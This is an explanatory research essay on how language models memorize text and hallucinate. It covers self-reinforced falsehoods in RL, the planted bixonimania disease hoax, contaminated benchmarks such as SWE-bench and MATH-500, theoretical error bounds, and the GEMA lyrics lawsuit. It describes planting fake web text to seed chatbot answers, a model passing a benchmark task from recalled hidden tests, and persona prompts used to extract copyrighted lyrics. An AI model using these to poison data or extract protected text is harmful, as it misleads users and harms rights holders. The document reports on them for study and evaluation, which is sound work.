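### Models that memorize their own hallucinations

In reinforcement learning, a common stage of post-training, a model learns from text it has written itself. It answers each question several times, usually with some reasoning before the final answer. When a question has a known answer, a program usually rewards the responses whose final answer is correct, and training makes each of those responses more probable as a whole, including the reasoning. A model could write that Mount Everest is in Arizona, correct itself, name the right mountain at the end and still receive the full reward.

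Anirudh Atmakuru and Tanya Goyal of Cornell University measured the consequences in *LLMs Memorize Their Own Hallucinations During Post-Training*, published in November 2026. They trained six open models from the Qwen and Olmo families on two sets of 3,609 questions, one about general trivia and the other about stories and articles. GPT-4.1-mini picked out a false statement from the reasoning in a correct response and wrote a multiple-choice question with that statement as one of four options. Atmakuru and Goyal then gave this question to copies of the model being trained, saved at nine points from the start of reinforcement learning to the end of the first pass.

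Their memorization score for each statement is:

score = average recall after the model trained on the statement − recall just before

Recall is 1 if a copy chooses the false statement and 0 if it doesn't. If the last copy before the update rejects the statement and three of the six later copies choose it, the score is 3/6 − 0 = 0.5, or 50 points. The table shows average scores for the six models. For comparison, it also shows scores for false statements from questions the models never trained on and from responses with a wrong final answer.

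| Source of the false statement | Stories and articles | Trivia |
|---|---|---|
| Correct responses, rewarded in training | 5.66 | 4.01 |
| Questions not used in training | 0.47 | −0.13 |
| Responses with a wrong final answer | −0.17 | −1.98 |

Over both sets of questions, recall of the rewarded statements rose by an average of 4.83 points, compared with 0.17 for untrained statements. The third group helps rule out the explanation that practising a topic makes any statement about it seem more familiar. If that were the cause, recall of false statements from wrong responses should have risen too. Recall of the rewarded statements generally stayed about the same after a second pass of training.

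Retracting a false statement made no measurable difference. On the trivia questions, scores for retracted and unretracted statements differed by at most 0.18 points in any model. GPT-4.1-mini sorted the statements into these groups, and a manual check found that 9 to 13 percent of its labels were wrong. These errors make the groups look more alike, but they are too few to hide a large difference.

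The multiple-choice format limits what the scores mean. Even before the reward, the models chose the false statement about 40 percent of the time for trivia and 74 percent for stories, compared with 25 percent for random guessing. One reason is that the options often didn't include a correct answer. Only 39 of 200 sampled trivia questions had one, and a check of the story questions found none that did. A model that picks its own false statement from four wrong options may just be choosing the least implausible one.

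Atmakuru and Goyal addressed part of this problem by replacing one option with "None of the above". After training on the false statement, the models chose that option 7.23 percentage points less often. In the 39 trivia questions that included the correct answer as an option, correct choices fell from 27 to 15, and choices of the hallucination rose from 8 to 14. The sample is small, but this result is the most direct evidence that a rewarded falsehood can displace a correct answer.

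Atmakuru and Goyal acknowledge that a model that chooses a false statement from a list might not write it in an ordinary answer, so they also measured the probability of the statement given only the original question. That probability rose sharply after the model trained on the statement and stayed higher, while statements from untrained questions showed no comparable increase. This makes the falsehoods more likely to appear in normal use, but the researchers don't report how often they did.

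A model that trains on its own responses can learn a falsehood it invented in one of them. If it later repeats the falsehood, a search of the pretraining data would find nothing, so an investigator could easily mistake the repetition for a new invention. The source would be among the responses generated during reinforcement learning, if the developer had kept them.

The models in the experiment already favoured many of the false statements before the reward, and some may have come from errors in the pretraining data rather than from invention. To find out which, researchers could search an open model's pretraining data for each statement and sample answers from copies saved before and after the reward. If the search finds no source and the statement becomes common only after the reward, the model probably invented it first and memorized it later.

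## Planted falsehoods and contaminated tests

Because outsiders can't retrain a commercial model with and without a given text, they can instead publish a false statement that nobody has made before and see whether chatbots repeat it. Benchmark makers are in a similar position because they wrote the questions and know which details a model could hardly have inferred.

### Bixonimania

Almira Osmanovic Thunström, a medical researcher at the University of Gothenburg, wanted to show her students how text on the web ends up in chatbots' answers. In early 2024 her team made up an eye disease called bixonimania, in which blue light from screens supposedly turns the eyelids pink. According to Smithsonian magazine's *Scientists Invented a Disease to Test Whether A.I. Knew It Was Fake*, the team published two blog posts and put two papers on a preprint server, a website for research that hasn't been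 peer reviewed. She told Scientific American, in *This researcher made up a disease to test AI. It failed miserably*, that she was targeting Common Crawl, the web collection that many developers train on.

Anyone who read the papers would have noticed the jokes. The name of the lead author translates roughly as "lying loser". *Bixonimania* (2024) describes a trial on "fifty made-up individuals", funded by the "Professor Sideshow Bob Foundation for its work in advanced trickery". The paper sorts people into skin types Q to Z, but the real scale runs from I to VI.

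Chatbots repeated the story anyway. According to Smithsonian magazine's summary of a 2026 report in *Nature*, Microsoft's Copilot called bixonimania "an intriguing and relatively rare condition" in April 2024. Google's Gemini said that excessive blue light caused it, and ChatGPT told users whether their symptoms matched the condition. Some questions named the disease, while others only described discoloured eyelids and blue light.

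Chatbots could have given some of these answers without having seen the planted text. Copilot's remark would suit almost any unfamiliar disease, so a model that accepted the name in the question could have written it. Gemini's answer is better evidence that the planted text was the source. If the question gave only the name, the link to blue light must have come from that text, and if the question described the symptoms, the name must have come from it. An answer that repeated a number from the fake papers would be even better evidence. *Using Machine Learning to Detect Bixonimania* (2024), the other fake paper, puts the prevalence at 1 in 90,000, which a chatbot would be very unlikely to guess.

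### Training or a web search?

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 1 December 2023 | GPT-4 Turbo's training data ends |
| March 2024 | First blog post about bixonimania |
| 26 April 2024 | First fake paper goes online |
| April 2024 | Copilot, Gemini and ChatGPT discuss the disease |
| 6 May 2024 | Second fake paper goes online |
| 27 November 2024 | A medical journal publishes an article that cites the hoax |
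| March 2026 | ChatGPT calls the disease probably made up, then real |
| April 2026 | *Nature* publishes its report |

The dates make it very unlikely that the answers of April 2024 came from training. The cutoff in the first row comes from *GPT-4 Turbo*, OpenAI's documentation for its newest model at the time. Developers need months to collect text, train a model on it and release the result, and by the end of April the first paper had been online for less than a week. Any chatbot that had the planted text must have found it by searching the web. Osmanovic Thunström recalls that the systems picked up the blogs and papers "immediately", which fits web search much better than training.

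The early answers therefore show that chatbots relied on bad web pages. The answers were hallucinations because they were false, but the chatbots hadn't learned the falsehoods in training. Much of the press coverage blurs this distinction, as does Osmanovic Thunström when she talks about what went into the training data.

Later answers are harder to classify because models released in 2025 could have been trained on the hoax. Osmanovic Thunström describes conversations in which a chatbot first suggested conjunctivitis and allergies, and suggested bixonimania only after she ruled those out and mentioned blue light. She doesn't say which system it was or whether it was searching the web. Tangermann, in *Researchers Invented a Fake Disease to Trick AI*, reports that ChatGPT told *Nature* the disease was probably "made-up, fringe, or pseudoscientific" and called it real a few days later. Different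 search results or random sampling could explain the change. To separate the effects of training from those of search, someone could turn off web access and describe the same symptoms to two models, one with training data ending before March 2024 and one with later data.

The hoax also got into the medical literature. Banchhor, Gupta and Mahendra (2024), in *Clinical and Dermoscopic Evaluation of Periorbital Melanosis and Its Psychological Impact*, studied 250 patients at a hospital in India who had dark circles under their eyes. One sentence of their discussion presents bixonimania as "an emerging form" of the condition and cites the hoax. Osmanovic Thunström believes this made chatbots more confident that the disease was real. That is plausible, but she offers no measurements. The article is harder for developers to filter out of their training data than the fake papers because it contains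 no jokes. The journal, *Cureus*, retracted it after *Nature* contacted the journal, and the preprint server withdrew *Bixonimania* on 10 April 2026.

We can no longer learn much about a chatbot's judgement by asking it about bixonimania. Many online articles now explain the hoax, so a model that calls the disease fake may have learned that from them. Benchmarks become less informative in the same way when their answers get into the training data.

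### A coding test with public answers

SWE-bench Verified was for a time the standard test of AI models' programming ability. It has 500 tasks, each based on a problem that was reported and later fixed in one of 12 public Python projects. The model gets the report and the code from before the fix, and has to write its own fix that passes tests it can't see. The real fixes are public, and many AI developers train on the projects that contain them.

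OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) explains why the company stopped reporting scores on the benchmark. In one task from the web framework Django, the hidden tests require a new option called "edit_only", but this name isn't in the task description, so a correct solution that used another name would fail. GPT-5.2 passed. In its reasoning, it recalled that Django had added "edit_only" around version 4.1 or 4.2, and expected the hidden tests to check the new behaviour.

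GPT-5.2's reasoning shows that it passed this task from memory, though the result would look like skill from the score alone and might look like a lucky guess from the code alone. The model may have remembered Django's published release notes rather than anything from the benchmark, and a programmer who knew the later version could have done the same. Either way, passing the task doesn't show that the model can solve a new problem.

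OpenAI also had GPT-5 question three models about the tasks for up to 15 turns each. Given only a task's ID, Gemini 3 Flash wrote out the fix with the correct line numbers, though it worded the task's title slightly differently. Claude Opus 4.5 quoted word for word a code comment that one fix had removed. This is weaker evidence of exposure to the benchmark, because the comment predated the fix and the model could have learned it from any earlier copy of the project.

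GPT-5 could see the real fixes and might have revealed something about them. Another model checked for this, and OpenAI's staff reviewed the published examples by hand. But OpenAI doesn't say what share of the tasks the models could recall, and it reports no comparison with tasks newer than the models.

Faulty tests made the contamination more important. OpenAI reviewed 138 tasks that an earlier model, o3, had often failed, and found serious flaws in about 82 (59.4 percent). If nobody could pass those 82 without inside knowledge, a model that lacked it could score at most about 84 percent, and the best models had already reached 80.9 percent. Near that limit, further gains would increasingly depend on remembering details such as "edit_only". OpenAI recommended SWE-bench Pro as a replacement, but later estimated that about 30 percent of SWE-bench Pro's tasks were broken too.

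### Completing half a question

The simplest test for contamination is to give a model the first part of a benchmark question and see whether it writes the rest. *Reasoning or Memorization?* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) tried this with MATH-500, a set of 500 mathematics problems. One problem asks for how many positive integers n > 1 the number 2²⁴ is a perfect nth power. Given only the words "For how many positive integers n > 1 is", Alibaba's Qwen2.5-7B completed the question exactly and then gave the right answer, 7. Meta's Llama 3.1 8B wrote a different question, about divisors.

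The table shows how often each model completed a question exactly from its first 60 percent.

| Test | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | 54.6% | 3.8% |
| AIME 2024 | 20.0% | 0.0% |
| AIME 2025 | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| LiveMathBench, May 2025 | 0.0% | 0.0% |

Without seeing the last 40 percent of each question, Qwen2.5-Math-7B also correctly answered 53.6 percent of the problems in MATH-500, but only 2 percent of those in LiveMathBench, which was released after the model. The two AIME rows are the best matched comparison because they come from the same American mathematics contest, a year apart. However, each contest has only 30 problems, so the difference is 6 correct answers against 0.

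This contamination had already misled researchers. Several teams had found that Qwen models improved on MATH-500 even when reinforcement learning rewarded them at random. Wu and colleagues repeated the training with newly generated arithmetic problems, and only correct rewards produced steady gains. They conclude that random rewards had merely helped the model retrieve memorized answers. The completion results support this conclusion, but long calculations are very different from contest problems, so the change of task may explain part of the difference in results.

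*How Much Is Left Matters* (Anand, 2026) measured how often the completion test gives a false alarm. Seven models, including newer ones from Qwen and Ai2, completed problems from AIME 2025 and 2026. None of the 420 attempts was an exact match when the models were given the first 60 percent of a problem, but 8.6 percent were when they were given the first 80 percent. Three of the models might have seen the 2025 problems, but the rate was still 6.2 percent on the 2026 ones, which none of them could have seen. AIME problems often end with a short request such as "Find m+n", which may be all that is left to write after the first 80 percent.

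To filter out predictable endings, Anand compared different families of models on the same questions. If most of them can complete a question, its ending is probably easy to guess. Given the first 60 percent of each question, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct completed 22.6 percent of MATH-500 by a looser standard than an exact match. After Anand removed the questions that other families could also complete reasonably well, 11.4 percent remained, compared with at most 1.6 percent for the models outside the Qwen2.5-Instruct family. This is still evidence that Qwen2.5 had seen the test. But a question that every family had memorized would also look easy to guess, so this method can miss contamination shared by all the families.

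Further training can also hide contamination. The Chinese company DeepSeek made one of its models by fine-tuning Qwen2.5-Math-7B. The original model completed 54.6 percent of MATH-500 problems exactly, while the fine-tuned version completed only 2.6 percent. The fine-tuned version may still benefit from having seen the problems, though Anand didn't test this.

### Altered and newer questions

Researchers can also change a question so that the memorized answer is wrong, as Fascendini and colleagues did with the cowboy's horse. Rewording a question without changing the answer is a weaker check, because the model may have trained on reworded copies. *Scalable and Reliable Evaluation of AI Knowledge Retrieval Systems* (2026) cites an experiment in which a model with 13 billion weights matched GPT-4's scores after training on paraphrased or translated test questions. The usual filters, which look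 for matching strings, had failed to remove those questions.

Questions newer than the model avoid most of these problems, but they don't stay new for long, and even a new question may closely resemble an older one. Anand notes that other researchers found that similar versions of several AIME 2025 problems were online before the contest. A new set can also be harder than the old one, so a lower score on it doesn't prove that the model had memorized the old questions.

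### Contaminated tests of hallucination

A test of factual accuracy is especially easy to contaminate, because its questions usually have short, fixed answers. Suppose a model has memorized the answers to a share *m* of the test, and would answer a share *a* of the other questions correctly. Its score will be:

score = m + (1 − m) × a

If a model answers 40 percent of unfamiliar questions correctly and has memorized the answers to 30 percent of the test, it will score 58 percent. Its error rate seems to have fallen from 60 to 42 percent, although it is still 60 percent on the questions the model hasn't memorized. A developer who tried out a remedy for hallucination at the same time might credit the remedy for the drop.

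Many wrong answers on TruthfulQA are falsehoods the model learned in training, which is why Bang and colleagues don't regard it as a test of hallucination. Now that the test has leaked into training data, many right answers may be memorized too. The score then depends largely on whether the model learned the falsehoods or the test's answers better, and is weak evidence of whether it makes things up.

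A model can complete the text of a test question it never saw in training. In *The Hidden Costs and Measurement Gaps of Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2025), Qwen2.5 models were tested on SimpleQA, a newer test with short factual questions. They completed at most 3.2 percent of the questions from the first 60 percent of the text, but up to 23.1 percent from the first 80 percent. Alibaba released these models in September 2024, a month before OpenAI published SimpleQA, so they were presumably guessing the last few words. The low figure doesn't show that newer models are uncontaminated, since they could have trained on the test after its publication.

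### What planted text adds

A corpus search can find a text that the model never learned. Anand searched two open collections for passages from MATH-500, then checked which problems Olmo 3 could complete by the looser standard. The model completed 1 of the 28 problems with a passage in the web collection, and 16 of the 163 with no passage in either collection. This is weak evidence because neither collection is exactly what Olmo 3 trained on, but completion evidently depended more on how predictable a problem was than on whether the search found a passage from it.

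Whoever plants text can make it as unpredictable as they like. Some benchmark makers put a canary string in their files, a long random code that developers can search for to exclude the files from training. If a model can recite a canary of 32 random hexadecimal digits, it must have trained on the string, because there are about 3 × 10³⁸ possibilities, too many for a lucky guess. The string may have come from an article that quoted it rather than from the test.

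Researchers who plant false texts can also choose at random which ones to publish, which nobody can do with text that is already on the web. Suppose they invent 20 villages and a founder for each, publish pages about 10 chosen at random, and keep the other 10 private. They later ask a new model, without web access, who founded each village. If it names 7 founders correctly and all 7 belong to published villages, chance is an unlikely explanation, because that would happen only about once in 650 times if publication made no difference. The experiment measures whether publishing a statement causes a model to repeat it, even when the model's training data is secret. Osmanovic Thunström's team had no unpublished disease to compare with bixonimania.

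## Theory: why memory limits produce errors

A model trained only on true statements would still write false ones, according to several mathematical arguments. Its training set can't cover everything people ask about, and the model can't store every detail of the text it was trained on. On this view, memorization and hallucination both result from fitting a limited model to a limited amount of text.

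### Facts seen once

In *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate*, Kalai and Vempala (2024) derived a minimum error rate for calibrated models on arbitrary facts, such as birthdays, which nobody can work out from other facts. A weather forecaster is calibrated if it rains on 30 percent of the days with a forecast of "30 percent chance of rain". Similarly, a language model is calibrated if all the statements it writes with about the same probability, say one in a million, also have that average probability in ordinary text.

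A calibrated model can still be wrong most of the time. If it has no information about someone's birthday and gives all 365 dates the same probability, it is calibrated, but 364 of those dates are wrong. Pretraining pushes models towards calibration because better calibration improves their predictions of text.

The bound has this form:

hallucination rate ≥ once-seen share − miscalibration − corrections

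The once-seen share is the number of facts stated exactly once in the training data, divided by the total number of training statements. Miscalibration measures how far the model's probabilities are from calibrated ones. Kalai and Vempala assume that all training statements are true and come independently from the same source as the text the model should imitate. They also assume that false statements vastly outnumber true ones, and that known facts give no clue to the missing ones.

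Suppose the training data contains 100 statements of birthdays. Twenty are about people whose birthday appears only once, and the other 80 are about a few celebrities. A method that goes back to Alan Turing uses the share that appears only once, here 20 percent, to estimate the share of further birthday statements that would be about people the model has never encountered. A calibrated model therefore gives about 20 percent of its probability to birthdays it has never seen. Since 364 of every 365 such guesses are wrong, it hallucinates about 19.9 percent of the time.

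If 20 of 100 people instead appeared once and the other 80 appeared ten times each, the data would contain 820 statements, and the once-seen share would be 20/820, or 2.4 percent.

The corrections matter for small samples. *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026) extended the bound to models that answer questions and can say "I don't know". For birthdays, its corrections are 2/364 and (35 + 6 ln N)/√N, where N is the number of training statements. With 100 statements, the second correction exceeds 6, so the bound guarantees nothing and the 20 percent is only an estimate. With 100 million statements and the same once-seen share, a perfectly calibrated model would almost certainly have an error rate of at least 18 percent.

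Better memory wouldn't prevent the unavoidable errors, because they concern facts that aren't in the training data. Kalai and Vempala show this with a hypothetical model that remembers its training data perfectly. In the birthday example, it would state a remembered fact 80 percent of the time and a random statement from outside its training data the other 20 percent. It is almost perfectly calibrated and hallucinates at close to the minimum rate. A model that only recited its training data would never be wrong, but it would be badly calibrated because it would assign no probability to new statements.

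Miao and Kearns (2025), in *Hallucination, Monofacts, and Miscalibration*, tested the relationship with very simple models that predict each item from the one before it. They trained the models on 10,000 film facts, each consisting of two actors, a title, a director, a genre and a year. As the once-seen share rose from 0 to 100 percent, the hallucination rate rose as predicted, but only from about 0 to about 50 percent, because the models' miscalibration also increased.

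The bound doesn't make hallucination inevitable in a finished chatbot. As OpenAI points out, a program that answers a fixed list of questions from a database and says "I don't know" to everything else never hallucinates. Such a program is poorly calibrated as a predictor of text, but most users would prefer it to one that guesses. Post-training can move a model toward this behavior, and it worsened GPT-4's calibration on a multiple-choice test.

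### Tests that reward guessing

Kalai and colleagues argue that developers' own tests discourage abstaining. Most tests give one point for a correct answer and none for a wrong answer or "I don't know". A model that is 10 percent sure can expect 0.1 points from guessing and nothing from abstaining, so it should always guess. In the 2025 version of the article, OpenAI examined ten popular benchmarks, including SWE-bench, and found that nine gave no credit for abstaining.

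Kalai and colleagues give an example of this effect from SimpleQA, a test of factual questions. OpenAI's o4-mini had slightly higher accuracy than its GPT-5-mini, but o4-mini answered almost every question and was wrong more than three quarters of the time, while GPT-5-mini abstained often and made far fewer errors.

They propose deducting points for errors and stating the deduction in the question. If an error costs *L* points and the model has a probability *c* of being right, its expected score from answering is:

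c − (1 − c) × L

This is positive only if *c* is greater than L/(1 + L). With a deduction of 3 points, the model should answer only if it is more than 75 percent sure.

They also tested how scoring affects the apparent value of a simple safeguard. Four models, including GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.5, answered each SimpleQA question twice and abstained if their answers disagreed. By our calculation from the published scores, GPT-5's wrong answers fell from 44 to 14 percent of the questions, and its correct answers from 49 to 42 percent. A developer who looked only at accuracy would reject the safeguard, but with one point deducted per error, GPT-5's score would rise from 0.05 to 0.28.

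When the question stated the scoring rule, the safeguard improved all four models' scores at every deduction, including zero. At zero, the researchers had the models choose the better of their two answers instead of abstaining, so that result is less impressive than it sounds. At deductions of 3 and 9 points, every model without the safeguard scored below zero, so it would have done better by abstaining on every question. This is good evidence of overconfidence, but the experiment doesn't measure how much of it comes from developers' efforts to raise benchmark scores.

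### Too little memory for each fact

The once-seen bound can't explain every fabrication. Most publications appear many times in the training data, in reference lists and on authors' websites, yet models often invent references. Kalai and Vempala suspect that the models' limited capacity is responsible. Hron and colleagues trained models on a known set of facts, and these models also made errors about facts they had seen up to 200 times.

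In *Hallucination is a Consequence of Space-Optimality*, Guo and Li (2026) proved that limited memory is enough to cause confident errors, even if a model has seen every fact and can reject any statement it doesn't recognize. In their setting, the model only has to distinguish learned facts from all other plausible statements.

Suppose the model has 4 bits of memory for each person's birthday. Four bits can store a number from 0 to 15, which isn't enough to identify one of 365 dates. One solution is a fixed formula that turns each pair of name and date into a number from 0 to 15, in effect at random. The model stores only the number for each person's true birthday. To check a date, it calculates the number for that name and date and compares it with the stored one.

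The true date always matches. Each of the 364 wrong dates also has a 1 in 16 chance of matching, so about 23 of them do, and nothing in memory distinguishes them from the true one. With 8 bits there are 256 possible numbers, so only one or two wrong dates match.

Guo and Li show that no method can do much better when true statements are rare among plausible ones. With *b* bits per fact, the best possible model accepts this share of false statements:

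2⁻ᵇ

The model also accepts these falsehoods with the same confidence as the facts, so no confidence threshold can filter them out. Guo and Li prove that forgetting some facts and storing the others in more detail instead would be less efficient under their measure of error, which is closely related to the one used in training. If developers make the model more cautious without giving it more memory, it will accept fewer falsehoods but also reject more facts.

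To test the theory, the researchers trained small models to recognize 15,145 random strings of 15 letters. The models gave some false strings as much confidence as the true ones, and one set of models came within about 12 percent of the theoretical minimum memory for the errors they made. Fine-tuned versions of Qwen3.5-2B, which learned 10,000 book numbers or random 13-digit numbers, came within 14 to 22 percent. These models judged strings the researchers gave them, while a chatbot has to compose its answer, so the theorem can't predict a chatbot's hallucination rate.

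Guo and Li conclude that a useful model would need unlimited memory to avoid all errors. This applies only if the number of plausible statements is unlimited. A birthday has 365 possibilities, so about 8.5 bits are enough to identify the right one.

Guo and Li argue that even a model with billions of weights can lack memory for rare facts, because training stores grammar and other general patterns first, since these reduce the training error more. They cite an experiment in which Pan and colleagues trained models on 400,000 made-up profiles. The largest model, with about 253 million weights, was right only about 40 percent of the time about people who appeared four times in the data. A model with 7.2 million weights made up almost all of its answers about the same people. The once-seen bound can't account for these errors, because each of these people appeared more than once.

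### Unavoidable but rare

In 2024 Xu, Jain and Kankanhalli concluded more broadly that any language model must hallucinate on infinitely many inputs, however its developers train it. In outline, such a proof lists all possible models, each infinitely many times. It then defines a hypothetical world in which the right answer to question *k* always differs from the *k*th model's answer.

Suzuki, He and colleagues (2025), in *Hallucinations are inevitable but can be made statistically negligible*, accept this result but deny that it matters in practice, because the chance of being asked any of an infinite set of questions can be very small. Suppose people ask question 1 half the time, question 2 a quarter of the time, question 3 an eighth of the time, and so on. A model that answered the first twenty questions correctly and every later one incorrectly would be wrong on infinitely many questions,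 but only about one in a million of its answers would be wrong.

Suzuki and colleagues prove that enough correct training data can make the probability of a hallucination arbitrarily small. Their proof uses a program called Rote Memorizer, which stores every question in the training data with its answer. It returns the stored answer when it is asked one of those questions and an empty text otherwise. This works only if the training data contains nearly every question that anyone will ask. With 26 letters and a space, there are about 4 × 10²⁸ possible texts of 20 characters, far more than any training set could contain. Suzuki and colleagues acknowledge that the amount of data can be enormous. They wanted to show only that the computability proofs don't explain the errors of real models, and their argument does show that.

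The negligibility result is compatible with the other two because it assumes unlimited training data and memory, while Kalai and Vempala assume limited data and Guo and Li assume limited memory. As the training data grew, nearly every fact that people ask about would appear repeatedly, and the share of facts seen only once would approach zero. Kalai and Vempala assume that the training data comes from the same source as the text the model should imitate, so Suzuki and colleagues misread the once-seen bound when they set it aside as a result about training data that differs from the real world.

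### Why learning may require memorization

Vitaly Feldman's *Does Learning Require Memorization?* (2020) concerns models that sort examples into categories, such as photos of birds by species. Real data includes many rare varieties with only one example each. A model can't distinguish an odd example that is typical of a rare variety from one that is mislabeled, so to do well on rare varieties it has to memorize such examples, including some that are mislabeled. This is worthwhile if the rare varieties together make up a large share of the cases the model will encounter later.

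An extension of Turing's method can estimate what a model would lose by ignoring everything it had seen only once. The share of future statements about people who appear once in the training data is roughly the share of training statements about people who appear exactly twice. If 10 of the 100 birthday statements are about people who appear twice, the model would have to guess roughly another 10 percent of birthdays, in addition to the 20 percent it has never seen.

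Guo and Li draw a similar conclusion about regularization, training techniques that discourage a model from fitting accidental details. These techniques filter out noise but also make a model less likely to store rare facts, because an isolated fact looks much like noise.

### What the theories predict about sources

| Argument | Training data | Memory | Where errors occur |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kalai and Vempala | True but incomplete | Unlimited | Facts missing from the data |
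| Guo and Li | True and complete | Limited | False statements that the model can't tell from stored facts |
| Suzuki and colleagues | True, as much as necessary | Unlimited | Questions too rare to appear in the data |
| Feldman | May contain mistakes | Enough for rare examples | Rare cases the model didn't memorize, and mistakes it did |

The training data in the first three rows contains no falsehoods, so under the definition used here, every false answer is an invention. A corpus search would find no source for the false statement, although it might find its parts. Checking whether the data contains the correct fact could help separate two of the explanations. If the fact is missing, incomplete data is the more likely cause. If it appears many times, limited memory is a better explanation, though the wording of the question can also lead to a wrong answer even when the model has stored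 the right one.

The bounds assume true training data and don't cover learned falsehoods or misplaced recall. OpenAI lists errors in the training data as an additional cause of hallucination but gives no formal analysis of them. The bounds can't predict how often a model will repeat "vegetative electron microscopy", or how often Whisper will write a subtitle credit over silence, so they can't be used to estimate what share of real hallucinations are inventions.

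Feldman's argument suggests why learned falsehoods are hard to avoid. A model that stores a rare fact after reading it once will also store a rare mistake, because a single sentence may not show whether it is true. During post-training, the models in *LLMs Memorize Their Own Hallucinations During Post-Training* also learned from false statements they had written themselves, so the assumption of error-free data fails even if the original training set had no errors.

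### Does less memorization mean more hallucination?

Reducing a model's memory for facts should increase its errors, unless it declines to answer more often. In Guo and Li's theory, cutting the memory for each fact from 8 bits to 4 raises the share of false statements that the model accepts as true from 1 in 256 to 1 in 16.

Storing a text's exact wording can take more memory than storing a fact it contains. Suppose a 50-token obituary contains a birthday, and a model that has never seen the obituary gives each token a probability of 0.5. Storing the exact text takes about 50 bits, but storing the date alone takes about 8.5. A model could therefore forget the wording, keep the birthday, and have room for other facts. Kalai and Vempala's bound also counts facts rather than sentences, so ten paraphrases of a birthday count as ten appearances of the same fact.

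*Too Big to Think* (2025) reports that its smallest model learned single-digit arithmetic well enough to answer some problems it hadn't seen. When the researchers trained it on arithmetic and facts together, it learned neither. They suggest that pressure to store facts may contribute to hallucination in larger models, but a failure in one tiny model is weak evidence for that.

Miao and Kearns provide the best evidence for a trade-off between invention and verbatim copying. They reduced hallucination by up to 40 percent by repeating as little as 5 percent of the training examples, and questioned the common practice of removing duplicates. Repetition also tends to make a model memorize wording, so keeping duplicates could reduce inventions but increase copying. However, the simple models in their first experiments wrote facts without a prompt. Such a model can lower its error rate by repeating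 familiar facts more often, which wouldn't help someone who asks about an obscure person.

Developers might be able to teach a model facts without making it memorize text verbatim by repeating the facts in different words. To test this, researchers could train one model on 20 identical copies of each made-up biography and another on 20 paraphrases of each, then ask both about the people and try to extract the original texts. If both models answered equally well but only the first recited the biographies, developers could reduce verbatim memorization without causing more hallucination. If the second model made more errors than the first, learning the facts would depend at least partly on exact repetition.

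## Court records: copyright, privacy and defamation

A court can order a developer to hand over training data and chat logs, and lawyers can question its staff under oath, so court records contain evidence about memorization that researchers can't collect themselves. But judges mostly see what the two sides choose to present. The standard of proof in civil cases also varies. English and American courts ask whether a claim is more likely true than not, while a German judge must be convinced that it is true, and none of these courts calculates a false-positive rate.

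### Why origin matters in law

| Output | Usual claim | Effect of calling it a hallucination |
|---|---|---|
| A passage that matches a protected work | Copyright | Helps if the match is a coincidence |
| A true private detail | Privacy or data protection | Helps little, because the detail is true |
| An invented accusation | Defamation, or inaccurate personal data | Concedes that the accusation is false |
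| An invented article under a real newspaper's name | Trade mark | Concedes that the newspaper didn't write it |

Copyright protects wording against copying, so someone who independently arrives at the same words doesn't infringe it. Truth is usually a defence to defamation but not to a breach of privacy. Whether the model memorized the information or made it up matters less to the victim. A person whose phone number a chatbot gives to strangers gets the same unwanted calls either way.

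### Nine German songs

GEMA, which collects royalties for songwriters and music publishers in Germany, sued two OpenAI companies over the lyrics of nine songs, including Kristina Bach's "Atemlos" and Herbert Grönemeyer's "Männer". Munich Regional Court I ruled largely in GEMA's favour on 11 November 2025 (LG München I, *Unzulässige Vervielfältigung durch Memorisierung von Werken im und durch KI-Sprachmodell*, 2025).

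GEMA's lawyers asked GPT-4 and GPT-4o for the lyrics of a named song, its chorus, or its first and second verses, and the models answered without searching the web. OpenAI didn't dispute that the lyrics were in the training data, a fact outsiders can rarely establish. The court therefore had to decide only whether the models had memorized the lyrics or produced them in some other way.

OpenAI argued that GEMA had provoked the outputs by repeatedly trying its prompts and by telling some of the chatbots that they were experts who could reproduce any lyrics correctly. To show how a user can steer a model, OpenAI submitted a riddle with 13 questions, such as what 6 times 6 is. Strung together, the answers formed lines from two of the songs. The court thought this example supported GEMA. Whoever wrote the riddle had to build the lyrics into the questions, while GEMA's prompts contained little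 more than a title, so the model had to supply the words.

The court ruled that the lyrics were too long and complex to have been reproduced by chance, citing *The Files are in the Computer*, but gave no calculation. The shortest passage it examined separately was four lines of "Männer" totaling 15 words, and the chorus of "36 Grad" has 25. Both are shorter than the roughly 37 words that extraction studies usually require. If a fluent model gives each token of an unfamiliar text a probability of 0.6, it will match 15 words about once in 27,000 attempts and 25 words about once in 21 million.

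GEMA asked for nine particular songs and got recognizable lyrics for all of them, which chance can't plausibly explain. The lines from "Männer" alone would be weak evidence, especially since they all begin with the same word. GEMA could have made a matched comparison by also asking for songs released after the models were trained.

### Real choruses with invented verses

OpenAI also argued that nearly all the outputs contained mistakes and were therefore hallucinations, not "regurgitation", its word for reproducing training data. For "36 Grad", the model produced the chorus word for word, followed by an invented first verse. For "Es schneit", it produced invented verses around a chorus that was correct except for punctuation and the spelling of one word.

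The court did not accept that an output had to be either reproduced or invented. It asked whether creative elements of the original were recognizable in the output, not whether the two texts gave the same overall impression. A correct chorus was enough to meet that test, however much invented text surrounded it. This is consistent with the extraction studies, in which a model can recall most of a passage and still get some words wrong.

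GEMA claimed that the models had memorized the complete lyrics and that random sampling of tokens caused the mistakes. The outputs can't confirm this, because a correct chorus doesn't show that the model also memorized the verses. Someone with access to the model could check by running a matched comparison on the real first verse of "36 Grad". The court didn't need to settle the point, since copying part of a song can infringe copyright.

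The court also held that the model itself contained copies of the lyrics, even if nobody can say which of its parameters hold them. It compared the model to an MP3 file, which discards some of the sound, and to a type of JPEG file that scatters an image's information. TechnoLlama, a legal blog, objects to describing this as storage. Authors have an exclusive right over reproduction, not memorization, so in its view what matters is that the model can reproduce the work. The distinction matters because if the model is itself a copy, a developer could infringe copyright just by distributing it, even if nobody ever typed a prompt.

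The court also considered research on memorization in deciding whether OpenAI was at fault. In 2021, researchers extracted more than 600 training passages from GPT-2, and OpenAI confirmed that the passages were in the training data. One of the researchers worked at OpenAI. The court concluded that the company had known about the risk of memorization since then and had acted at least negligently.

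The court dismissed one of GEMA's claims, that the chatbot had violated the songwriters' personality rights by attributing altered lyrics to them. But the invented verses did not excuse the copying.

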